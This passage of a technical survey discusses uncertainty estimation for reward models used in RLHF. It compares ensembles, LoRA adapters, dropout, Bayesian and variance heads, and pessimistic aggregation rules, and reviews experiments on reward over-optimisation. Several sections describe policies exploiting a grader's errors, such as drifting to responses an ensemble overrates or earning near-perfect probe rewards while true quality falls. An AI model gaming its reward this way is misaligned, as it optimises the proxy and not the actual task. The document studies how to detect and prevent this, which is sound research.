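An ensemble needs far fewer parameters if its members share one main network and differ only in their heads. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and each small head turns z into a score. With M parameters in the network and L in each of k heads, the total is M + kL. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, train several linear heads this way and take the minimum of their scores. *RewardUQ* freezes the network, uses small neural networks as heads, and penalises each head during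 training for moving away from its random starting weights. Training overrides this penalty where the data determine the score, so the heads agree there, but elsewhere each head stays near its own random start and they disagree. All the heads use the same embedding, however, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn that sharing the network may considerably limit how much they can differ.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise in which the developer freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only an adapter, a correction BA that is the product of two narrow matrices. The adapters often have less than 1% as many parameters as the original model. Each ensemble member has its own adapters and its own head, so the members can differ in how they represent text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adapters alone did not turn a language model into a good reward model, so they first trained the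 whole network on part of the preference data and added the adapters afterwards.

LoRA members can also end up too similar. B usually starts at zero, so all members start with the same representation. Zhai and colleagues found that the spread among members was a poor guide to uncertainty, which they attributed to a lack of diversity. To fix this, they stack the A matrices of all the members and add a loss term that favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values) relative to the overall size of the weights. The nuclear norm is a computable substitute for the number of independent rows in the stack, which is lowest when the members are copies of one another. The added term makes the members' weights differ, but members with different weights can still give a new response the same wrong score.

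None of these ensembles directly measures distance from the training data. On unfamiliar text, members disagree if they happen to extrapolate differently, and agree if they all learned the same shortcut. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two answers score almost equally, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimising a policy moves its outputs away from the decision boundary.

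The choice of rule also matters when the ensemble members nearly agree. Suppose all five members reward length, with weights of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 per unit. For a response of length ℓ, the mean score is ℓ and the standard deviation is 0.063ℓ. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.937ℓ, so longer responses always score higher. Subtracting the variance with λ = 0.5 gives ℓ − 0.002ℓ², which peaks at a length of 250 units. A variance penalty therefore eventually halts this kind of extrapolation, but the policy may have gone far past the useful length by then.

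### Dropout at test time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction p of a layer's units at each step. If the developer leaves it on at test time, each pass over the same input gives a slightly different score, and the standard deviation of those scores is used as the uncertainty. The developer can therefore use one trained network instead of an ensemble. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the output layer of a language model trained directly on preferences, and computes the reward from how much that training raised or lowered the probability of the response.

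The method is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but its spread is only loosely connected to the amount of data. If dropout comes just before a linear head with weights θⱼ, and the remaining units are scaled up to compensate, the variance of the score is

p/(1 − p) · Σ θⱼ² zⱼ²

The number of similar training examples does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the result only through the weights. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) notes that, for networks in general, the dropout rate p and the weights together set the size of the stated uncertainty. A developer who picks p by habit is therefore also picking the size of the penalty.

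Dropout's uncertainty estimate can fail to increase on inputs far from the training data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to the training examples. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased with distance from the data, as it should, while the dropout network's stayed nearly uniform. The comparison used small artificial data sets, so it doesn't show how often this failure occurs in language models.

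### A Bayesian linear head

With a linear head, a developer can calculate the uncertainty instead of sampling it. Let the reward be θ · z, and assume before seeing any data that each weight in θ follows a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/a. After training, a normal distribution also approximates the remaining uncertainty about θ (this is the Laplace approximation). Its covariance is H⁻¹, where

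H = aI + the sum over comparisons of w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

This has the same form as the penalties that Jin et al. and Zhu et al. analysed. Suppose there are two features, a = 1, and 99 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. If we leave out w for simplicity, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with one unit of the first feature then has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one unit of the second feature gives 1 and three units of the second give 3.

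This uncertainty is epistemic, as the theory requires, because it shrinks with more comparisons along a direction and grows with distance along an untested one. *RewardUQ* leaves out w in practice, because keeping it would mean recalculating every weight whenever new data changed θ. Since w is at most 1/4, omitting it makes the stated uncertainty too small by a factor of at least two in well-tested directions, and the multiplier on u has to be larger to compensate.

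*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula that can be added to a finished reward model. With embeddings of d numbers, it takes about d² operations per response, much less computation than running the network. But its matrix sums the embeddings of individual responses instead of the differences between the two embeddings in each pair. If every training response is polite, the formula counts politeness as thoroughly tested, even though no comparison has shown how it should affect the reward, and a rude response can get a small penalty. The proof that u limits the error assumes an infinitely wide network and allows an additional constant error that the penalty leaves out.

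Like Zhu and colleagues' penalty, this one also leaves out any uncertainty about the embedding itself, as Eisenstein and colleagues note.

### Heads that predict a variance

The estimators so far try to measure what a grader has not learned. Another family trains the grader to output a variance alongside its reward. In the version that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study, one linear head gives the mean reward m of a response and another gives its variance v, which a smooth function keeps positive. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

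Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, a larger variance moves the prediction towards 50% and reduces the loss. If it ranks the pair correctly, a smaller variance does. Training therefore raises the variance for the kinds of response on which annotators contradict the model or one another.

The variance head estimates aleatoric uncertainty, as the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) classifies it, and nothing in the loss ties that estimate to a shortage of data. On unfamiliar text, the variance head extrapolates just as the reward head does, and its estimate may fall towards zero. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) nevertheless proposes such a model for both noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs, and tests it on both. If its variance does rise on unfamiliar inputs, that is because of how the trained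 network happens to generalise, since the likelihood does not require it.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not determine the size of the variance. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, but it turns m − λv into 2m − 4λv, which can rank responses differently. The standard-deviation rule avoids this problem because its penalty doubles along with the mean.

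Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, recording whether the quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, and Φ⁻¹ turns each into a number of standard deviations, then

√v = (t₂ − t₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and m = t₁ + √v · Φ⁻¹(q₁)

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower one 98% of the time and the higher one still 50%, the standard deviation is about 0.5. Existing preference data rarely include labels for whether a response passes a threshold, so Fang and colleagues made them from the scores of other reward models or of language-model judges. The scale of the variance therefore depends on those graders, including their mistakes.

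### When unfamiliar text looks familiar inside the network

Separate heads, Bayesian heads and variance heads all work from the embedding z. If the network gives a strange response the same embedding as an ordinary one, every calculation based on z gives the two responses the same reward and the same uncertainty, regardless of H or the number of heads.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this failure in image classifiers feature collapse. A network trained to separate cats from dogs can discard details that don't help with that task, including those that would show that a picture is of neither. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains why measuring distance in the embedding then doesn't help. If the network maps a novel input to the same point as a familiar one, both are equally far from every category's centre. A reward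 model could do the same if it learned to detect a confident, well-organised argument and discarded the details that distinguish a valid argument from an invalid one.

Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process does not help by itself, because it also uses the collapsed embedding. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) combines it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In a suitable network, this keeps distances between embeddings roughly in line with distances between inputs. Xu and colleagues apply the combination to their pairwise reward model, which divides the predicted gap by an uncertainty factor. The factor is near 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones, so it moves the predicted preference towards 50%. Unlike the uncertainty of a Bayesian linear head, this factor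 has a ceiling, because the final layer converts the embedding into cosine waves of fixed height.

For text, it is less clear which distances the network should preserve. Changing one digit in a proof can make it worthless, while a paraphrase can change every word without affecting the quality. Full ensembles offer a different kind of protection, because separately trained networks may not all discard the same details. This is a reason to vary the pretraining as well as the final layer, though networks trained on similar text may still discard many of the same details.

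### One formula behind the rules

The aggregation rules began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the pessimistic ones from a single principle. Let p be the distribution of rewards that the developer considers plausible for a response. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

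r̃ = minimum over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Let Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)] be the rescaling factor. The log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities is then −r/β − log Z, so

KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q[r]/β − log Z

Multiplying this by β and adding E_q[r] cancels the expected reward, leaving

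r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is only the start of a series. The next term is κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. As β grows, the penalty for changing p becomes too large for the adversary to change it, so every term after μ vanishes and the mean rule remains. As β approaches zero, that penalty disappears and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score in the ensemble, which gives the minimum.

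Each member alone would multiply a response's original probability by e^(rᵢ/τ), where τ is the KL coefficient in the policy's objective. If β equals τ, the pessimistic reward multiplies that probability by the harmonic mean of these factors, which the smallest ones dominate. The mean rule multiplies it by their geometric mean.

Penalising uncertainty is an assumption that does not follow from probability theory. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment, which averages over reward uncertainty with no adversary, gives a response the value +β log E_p[e^(r/β)]. This is never lower than the mean reward, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. The pessimistic version is preferable because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates.

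### Choosing λ

The formula shows what the variance rule leaves out. For the example's responses A and B, it gives these values:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.52 | −14.80 |

With a mild penalty, both versions still rank B higher. With a strong penalty, the variance rule lowers B's score far below 0.5, the lowest score any ensemble member gave it. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. This does no harm here because B is the worse response, but the rule would also over-penalise a good response that one member overrates.

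The variance rule also does not account for the direction of the disagreement. Suppose four members score a response at 2.3 and one scores it at −2.2. Its mean and variance are the same as B's, so at β = 1 the rule also gives it −0.22. The full formula gives it −0.63 and B 0.72, because a lone low score, unlike a lone high one, suggests that the response may be bad.

For a normal distribution, Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the policy's KL coefficient, so that λ needs no separate tuning. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some runs, which would imply λ = 50, but the λ they used in reinforcement learning was 0.1. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not be equal, and they suspect that a hand-tuned λ partly corrects for badly calibrated variances. If the members' free constants inflate the spread, a small λ is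 appropriate, but if the ensemble's standard deviation is half the true value everywhere, λ has to be four times as large.

A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is √(2/(k − 1)) of the true value, or about 71% with five members. Reducing this to 10% would take 201 members. With five members, one response in twenty will by chance have an estimated variance below 18% of the true value, and a policy choosing among many responses will tend to favour these. The lopsidedness of the scores is even harder to estimate, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the simple variance formula for small ensembles despite its faults.

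No value of β stops response C from being chosen in the example. The adversary can only reweight rewards to which the ensemble assigns some probability, and the lowest score any member gave C is 2.9. Fitting a normal distribution to the scores allows lower values, but the true reward of 0.2 lies 44 standard deviations below the mean.

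## Tests on fixed data: does the stated uncertainty follow the error?

An uncertainty penalty lowers the right scores only if the uncertainty is high where the grader is wrong. Researchers can check this without training a policy by comparing the grader's stated uncertainty with its errors on responses that already have trusted labels.

### Calibration measures

A reward model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what people choose. Among pairs for which it gives the first response an 80% chance, annotators should pick that response 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the likelier choice, and compute

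ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the model is 90% confident but 80% accurate on half the pairs, and 60% confident and 60% accurate on the other half, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 5%.

A low ECE is not enough to make a penalty work. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a model can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. This is true of a reward model that always gives the first response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, if the responses are in random order. ECE also does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which a penalty needs, from aleatoric uncertainty.

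### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the epistemic part directly. Each member of their ensembles began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised one and trained the whole network on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They trained each member on a different random half of the data, with every comparison counted twice.

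The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and the amount of data. Gleave and Irving then used the uncertainty for active learning, which means using the model to choose the next comparisons for people to label. At each step, they used the 417-million-parameter ensemble to pick one of 16 random comparisons, up to a total of 4,096. They tried picking the comparison with the least confident prediction, the most disagreement among members, or the highest reward from a randomly chosen member. None of these rules led to significantly better accuracy than picking at random.

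This failure could have come from bad uncertainty estimates, from the selection rules, or from comparisons that were all about equally informative. To test the estimates themselves, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the size of the error was 0.25 with 3 members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variance in the error.

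Suppose that disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.36. About a quarter of the responses in the worst tenth by error would then have below-median disagreement, and so a below-median penalty, compared with half if disagreement were unrelated to error. The measure of error also treats overrating and underrating alike, whereas training pushes a policy only towards the responses that the grader overrates.

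Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with little data because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Giving the members different data did not significantly help. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead, and speculated from the upward trend that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. They did not vary the pretraining, so their explanation remained a conjecture. Their tests covered only summaries.

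### RewardUQ's comparison

That study used models that are very small by current standards and tested only one kind of estimator. *RewardUQ* compares four estimators on recent models: an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 passes, and a Bayesian linear head.

The starting models come from two families, the first of which is Qwen3, a general-purpose family tested here from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The second, Skywork-Reward-V2, consists of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout need more computing power, so the comparison includes them only up to 4 billion parameters. Each method learned from three preference data sets in turn: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the mixture used for the Tulu 3 language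 model (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

Each method gives a response a reward interval, r ± βu, where r is the predicted reward, u is its uncertainty and β is a fixed multiplier. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs with a confident and correct prediction, and the confident-false rate is the share with a confident but wrong one. Confident-false pairs are the dangerous ones for a penalty, because the worse response still scores higher after the uncertainty is subtracted.

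The intervals also give bounds on the preference probability. If two responses have rewards of 1 ± 0.4 and 0 ± 0.4, the gap lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so the chance that people prefer the first response lies between 55% and 86%. The bound calibration error measures how far the actual frequencies fall outside such bounds. If people choose the first response in 90% of pairs with these bounds, the error is 4 percentage points, and if they choose it in 80%, the error is zero. Very wide intervals always pass this test, so a low error means little without the confident-true rate.

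To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the rates into one score. With W for accuracy, CT for the confident-true rate and CF for the confident-false rate, the score is

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

The Bayesian head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that freeze the network did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. They did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also train the rest of the network, when they started from plain Qwen3. This agrees with the earlier point that a head can only use what the embedding contains.

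The score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The confident-false rate fell with size, but more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. A model can make fewer confident errors and still be more overconfident. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 pairs wrong, 6 of them confidently, and a larger one gets 15 wrong, 5 of them confidently. The share of errors made with confidence rises from 20% to 33%, so the uncertainty estimate flags a smaller share of the larger model's mistakes. The predictions of the 0.6-billion-parameter models clustered near 50%, but the few confident ones were also slightly overconfident.

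Calibration was mostly acceptable, with ECE usually below 0.10 and bound calibration error usually below 0.04. The exception was the ensemble of heads on the largest plain Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters), where the bound calibration error rose sharply. *RewardUQ* suggests overfitting as the cause.

Two features of the comparison limit what a developer can conclude from it. The multiplier β was 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so a method's rate of confident predictions depends partly on this setting. Although the choice of starting model mattered so much, all members of any one ensemble shared the same one, so the results do not test Gleave and Irving's explanation, which concerns differences within an ensemble.

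### Keeping only the confident half

Another test asks whether a grader is more accurate on the responses it claims to be sure about. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used three data sets in which individual responses have numerical ratings. For each method they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest stated uncertainty and measured the mean squared error of the predicted ratings:

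| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Ensembles and dropout both did better than a random half in every test, but neither was consistently better than the other. Part of the gain may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, because each method also makes its own predictions of the ratings.

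Pan and colleagues' own method trains the grader to predict quantiles of the rating, such as the value that the rating has a 10% chance of falling below. It then uses held-out data to choose intervals wide enough to contain 90% of the actual ratings. This is a form of conformal prediction, and its guarantee holds whatever the shape of the errors, provided that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Optimisation breaks that condition, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the intervals unreliable. The intervals also widen when raters disagree, so a penalty based on their width would include aleatoric uncertainty. Pan and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning but evaluated it only on the fixed test sets.

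### Uncertainty on shifted inputs

In the best-known study of uncertainty under distribution shift, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to label images, sort newsgroup posts and predict clicks on advertisements, then changed the inputs step by step. They distorted the images in 16 ways, each at 5 strengths. With every method, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant fitted to held-out data, worked well on familiar inputs but fell behind other methods as the shift increased, and on the advertising data it was worse than no correction.

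Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Methods that put uncertainty only in the last layer did worse than an ordinary network on shifted images and on unfamiliar text, where they made more confident mistakes. This is discouraging for reward models with several heads on one frozen network. The result for ensembles may not carry over to reward models, since Ovadia and colleagues trained every member from scratch and their ensembles had the kind of diversity that Gleave and Irving found missing after fine-tuning.

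The translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues shows a similar loss of calibration in reward models. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.5% on English summaries and 20.0% on translated summaries. Translating only the prompts lowered the ECE to 10.8%, which is consistent with their finding that the model relied little on prompts.

They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs using the rewards alone, with a quantity called the energy score:

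−log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

A high score is meant to indicate an unfamiliar pair. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar pair, the score ranked them correctly 73% of the time when the responses were translated and 63% when the prompts were translated, compared with 50% for guessing. It would be useless as a penalty against over-optimisation because it falls whenever either reward rises. A response that the grader overrates therefore looks more familiar, and training a policy to raise its reward makes its responses harder to detect as unfamiliar. The score also depends on the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry rewards.

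Later studies with stronger graders find that errors on shifted inputs are often systematic. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not change which response is better. Accuracy fell substantially even after small changes, sometimes to well below the 50% expected from guessing, so in those cases the models usually preferred the worse response. Training a reward model to score paraphrases similarly made it more robust, including to other kinds of rewriting.

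Process reward models score the steps of a solution, usually by estimating the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they overestimate this chance, especially for solutions written by weaker language models and for harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Further training on the estimates removed most of the bias, while other calibration methods did poorly on the AIME problems.

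*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two causes of such errors:

estimate − q₂ = (estimate − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success rate of the model that produced the training data, starting from the same partial solution, and q₂ is the success rate of the model now being graded. The first difference is the grader's failure to learn its training task. The second arises because the task has changed. Even a perfectly trained grader would overrate a weaker model's partial solutions. Every member of an ensemble trained on the same data would do so too, and they would not disagree, so the ensemble would give no sign of the error. In the paper's experiments with visual mathematics problems, the errors were biased upwards on familiar problems and more so on unfamiliar ones.

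### What a fixed test set leaves out

All these tests use responses chosen in advance, while a policy under optimisation searches for responses with high scores. Suppose the grader confidently overrates one in 100,000 of the starting model's responses. A test set of 5,000 responses has about a 5% chance of containing any of them. Best-of-1,000 on 500 prompts scores 500,000 responses, which should include about five, and it will pick each one unless another response to the same prompt scores higher. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other things that affect a training run. That makes the comparison cleaner, but such rare errors hardly affect its results.

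*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fixed test misleading developers about which grader to use. Its judges decide whether an answer to a science question meets each criterion in a list, and the weighted total is the reward. Four judges are probes, simple linear classifiers that read the internal state of a frozen Qwen3 model. The fifth writes out its verdicts. Xie and colleagues compared all five judges' verdicts with GPT-4o's on fixed answers, then used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 reserved questions.

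| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with any of the judges improved on the untrained policy's score of 0.232. But the judge that did best on fixed answers produced the worst of the trained policies, while the one that did worst produced the second-best.

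The rewards late in training suggest a reason. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. After 800 steps, the 8B probe gave every sampled answer a reward close to 1, with an average standard deviation within groups of 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts. GRPO normally divides by this standard deviation, so it would turn the 8B probe's tiny differences into full-sized rewards and penalties, whether or not they reflected the quality of the answers. The probe's average reward was 1.000, but GPT-4o gave the resulting policy only 0.506 on the reserved questions. One of that policy's answers contained repeated formatting debris, and GPT-4o scored it zero.

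The evidence is thin. Xie and colleagues inspected only eight groups of four answers per judge and trained with one random seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst policies, 0.573–0.708 and 0.432–0.575, just overlap. They also fitted separate probes for training, using fewer answers than for the probes in the fixed test. They measured the rewards only after 800 steps, so the near-constant scores could be a result of the policy exploiting the probe as well as a cause of its poor training.

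A better test is to label the policy's own responses while it trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this for a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The judge was calibrated once, on answers from four other language models, and stayed fixed while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained against it. In each run, 25,600 of the policy's answers were checked against an answer key that the judge never saw. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the judge was slightly underconfident and the policy did not learn to exploit it.

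This result is a partial exception to Ovadia and colleagues' finding that calibration rarely holds up when the data shift. It comes from a short run on questions with exact answers, where the policy may not have moved far from the kinds of answers used for calibration. An average gap can also hide answers that the judge overrates, if it underrates others by enough to offset them.

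## Experiments with a simulated true reward

To study the rare responses that a fixed test set misses, researchers have to run the optimisation and measure the true reward of its outputs. Most follow Gao and colleagues in using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In games and simulated robotics, a programmed reward can serve the same purpose.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

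Coste and colleagues were the first to test pessimistic ensembles in language model training. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to generate two responses to each of 46,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public kit for simulating training on human feedback. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, and they labelled the response with the higher gold score "preferred". In a second copy of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

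Coste and colleagues then trained ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seed. The models in each ensemble had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. They compared the mean, the minimum and the variance rule with the average result of using each member alone.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats of KL divergence, and took about 700 hours on A100 processors. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold score never began to fall under the minimum or the variance rule, with or without label noise. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

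Coste and colleagues report those two percentages for all three rules, including the plain mean, although they are often credited to pessimism. Unlike the other two rules, the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, over-optimisation was hard to observe within 12,500 responses, so there was little for any rule to prevent.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained the policy for 3,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for this purpose. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably lowering the gold score, and the noisy-label runs stayed stable when extended to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a coefficient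 of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower. In practice, the uncertainty penalty therefore helped by allowing a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance within the ensemble during these runs. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when the policy trained on the mean minus 0.1 times the variance. Without the penalty, the policy drifted towards responses on which the ensemble members disagreed.

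The members also failed differently. In best-of-n, optimising against the member with the worst loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to over-optimisation, while optimising against others with a lower loss did. Some of the errors that optimisation exploited must therefore have come from chance in training, and disagreement between seeds can expose such errors. A developer with only one reward model could not have told from its held-out loss whether optimising against it would lead to over-optimisation.

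### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

Coste and colleagues also counted how often each ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's response to the same prompt. A figure of 50% means no difference. These are the results with noisy labels:

| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
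| 44 million | best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging alone accounts for most of the advantage, and the penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, which is nearly the whole gain for the smallest reward models. The reinforcement-learning figures are noisier, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points across the five single models.

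Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results with efficient ensembles agree with the best-of-n results above. Their policy and reward models had 7 billion parameters, and they used GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model to judge the responses. Three-member ensembles consistently beat a single reward model in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation made no significant difference for any multiple they tried.

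This may be because best-of-n stopped at 200 responses, or about 4.3 nats, roughly half what Coste and colleagues reached, and because the ensemble had only three members, which is very few for estimating a spread. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the typical error in the estimated variance is as large as the variance itself.

The choice of architecture also mattered little. After reinforcement learning, policies trained with separate adapters scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and those trained with heads on a shared network scored 4.20. Given the stated margins of error, 0.12 and 0.10, this is weak evidence in favour of adapters.

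### Making the members disagree more

If ensemble members that share a starting point are too alike, making them differ more should make the penalty more useful. Zhai and colleagues tested this with the diversity term described earlier, which pushes the weights of five LoRA adapters apart. Their summarisation experiment used a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, proxies built on a 350-million-parameter model, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model that relabelled all the training pairs.

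Disagreement among the ordinary adapters rose sharply between 0 and 50 nats of KL divergence, where the summaries were still good. It was then hardly any different for the over-optimised summaries that appeared between 50 and 100 nats. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range. This makes it much more useful for a penalty, which would then penalise good summaries less than bad ones.

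The study's cleanest comparison uses the same diverse ensemble with and without a penalty. The policy trained on the mean score over-optimised markedly despite the ensemble's diversity. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean stopped the gold score from declining and raised its final value, over four random seeds, though the proxy score ended lower. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the penalty also kept the policy away from some good but unfamiliar responses.

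Their other main comparison is between the whole method and training with one fully fine-tuned reward model. The penalised ensemble won by a large margin, but this combines the effects of averaging, adapters and the penalty. In the question-answering version, the proxies were trained on human labels rather than labels from the "gold" model. The gold model was smaller than the proxies, with 3 billion parameters to their 7 billion, but it had more training data. A higher gold score there means that a second reward model scored the responses higher, which is weaker evidence than a higher score from a model that had generated the proxies' labels.

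The diversity term had little effect on accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy was 69.7% with or without it for summaries, and rose from 71.0% to 72.0% with it for question answering. The term helped mainly during optimisation, so a developer looking only at test accuracy might have dropped it.

### One adversary for all responses

An ordinary uncertainty penalty uses a separate worst case for each response. This can be too pessimistic, because a single reward model may not be wrong about every response at once. AdvPO, the adversarial policy optimisation method of Zhang, Ton and colleagues, uses one worst case for the whole policy.

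Let ŵ be the trained weights of the reward model's final layer. Imagine an adversary who may replace them with any weights w in a confidence region around ŵ:

(w − ŵ)ᵀ M (w − ŵ) ≤ b²

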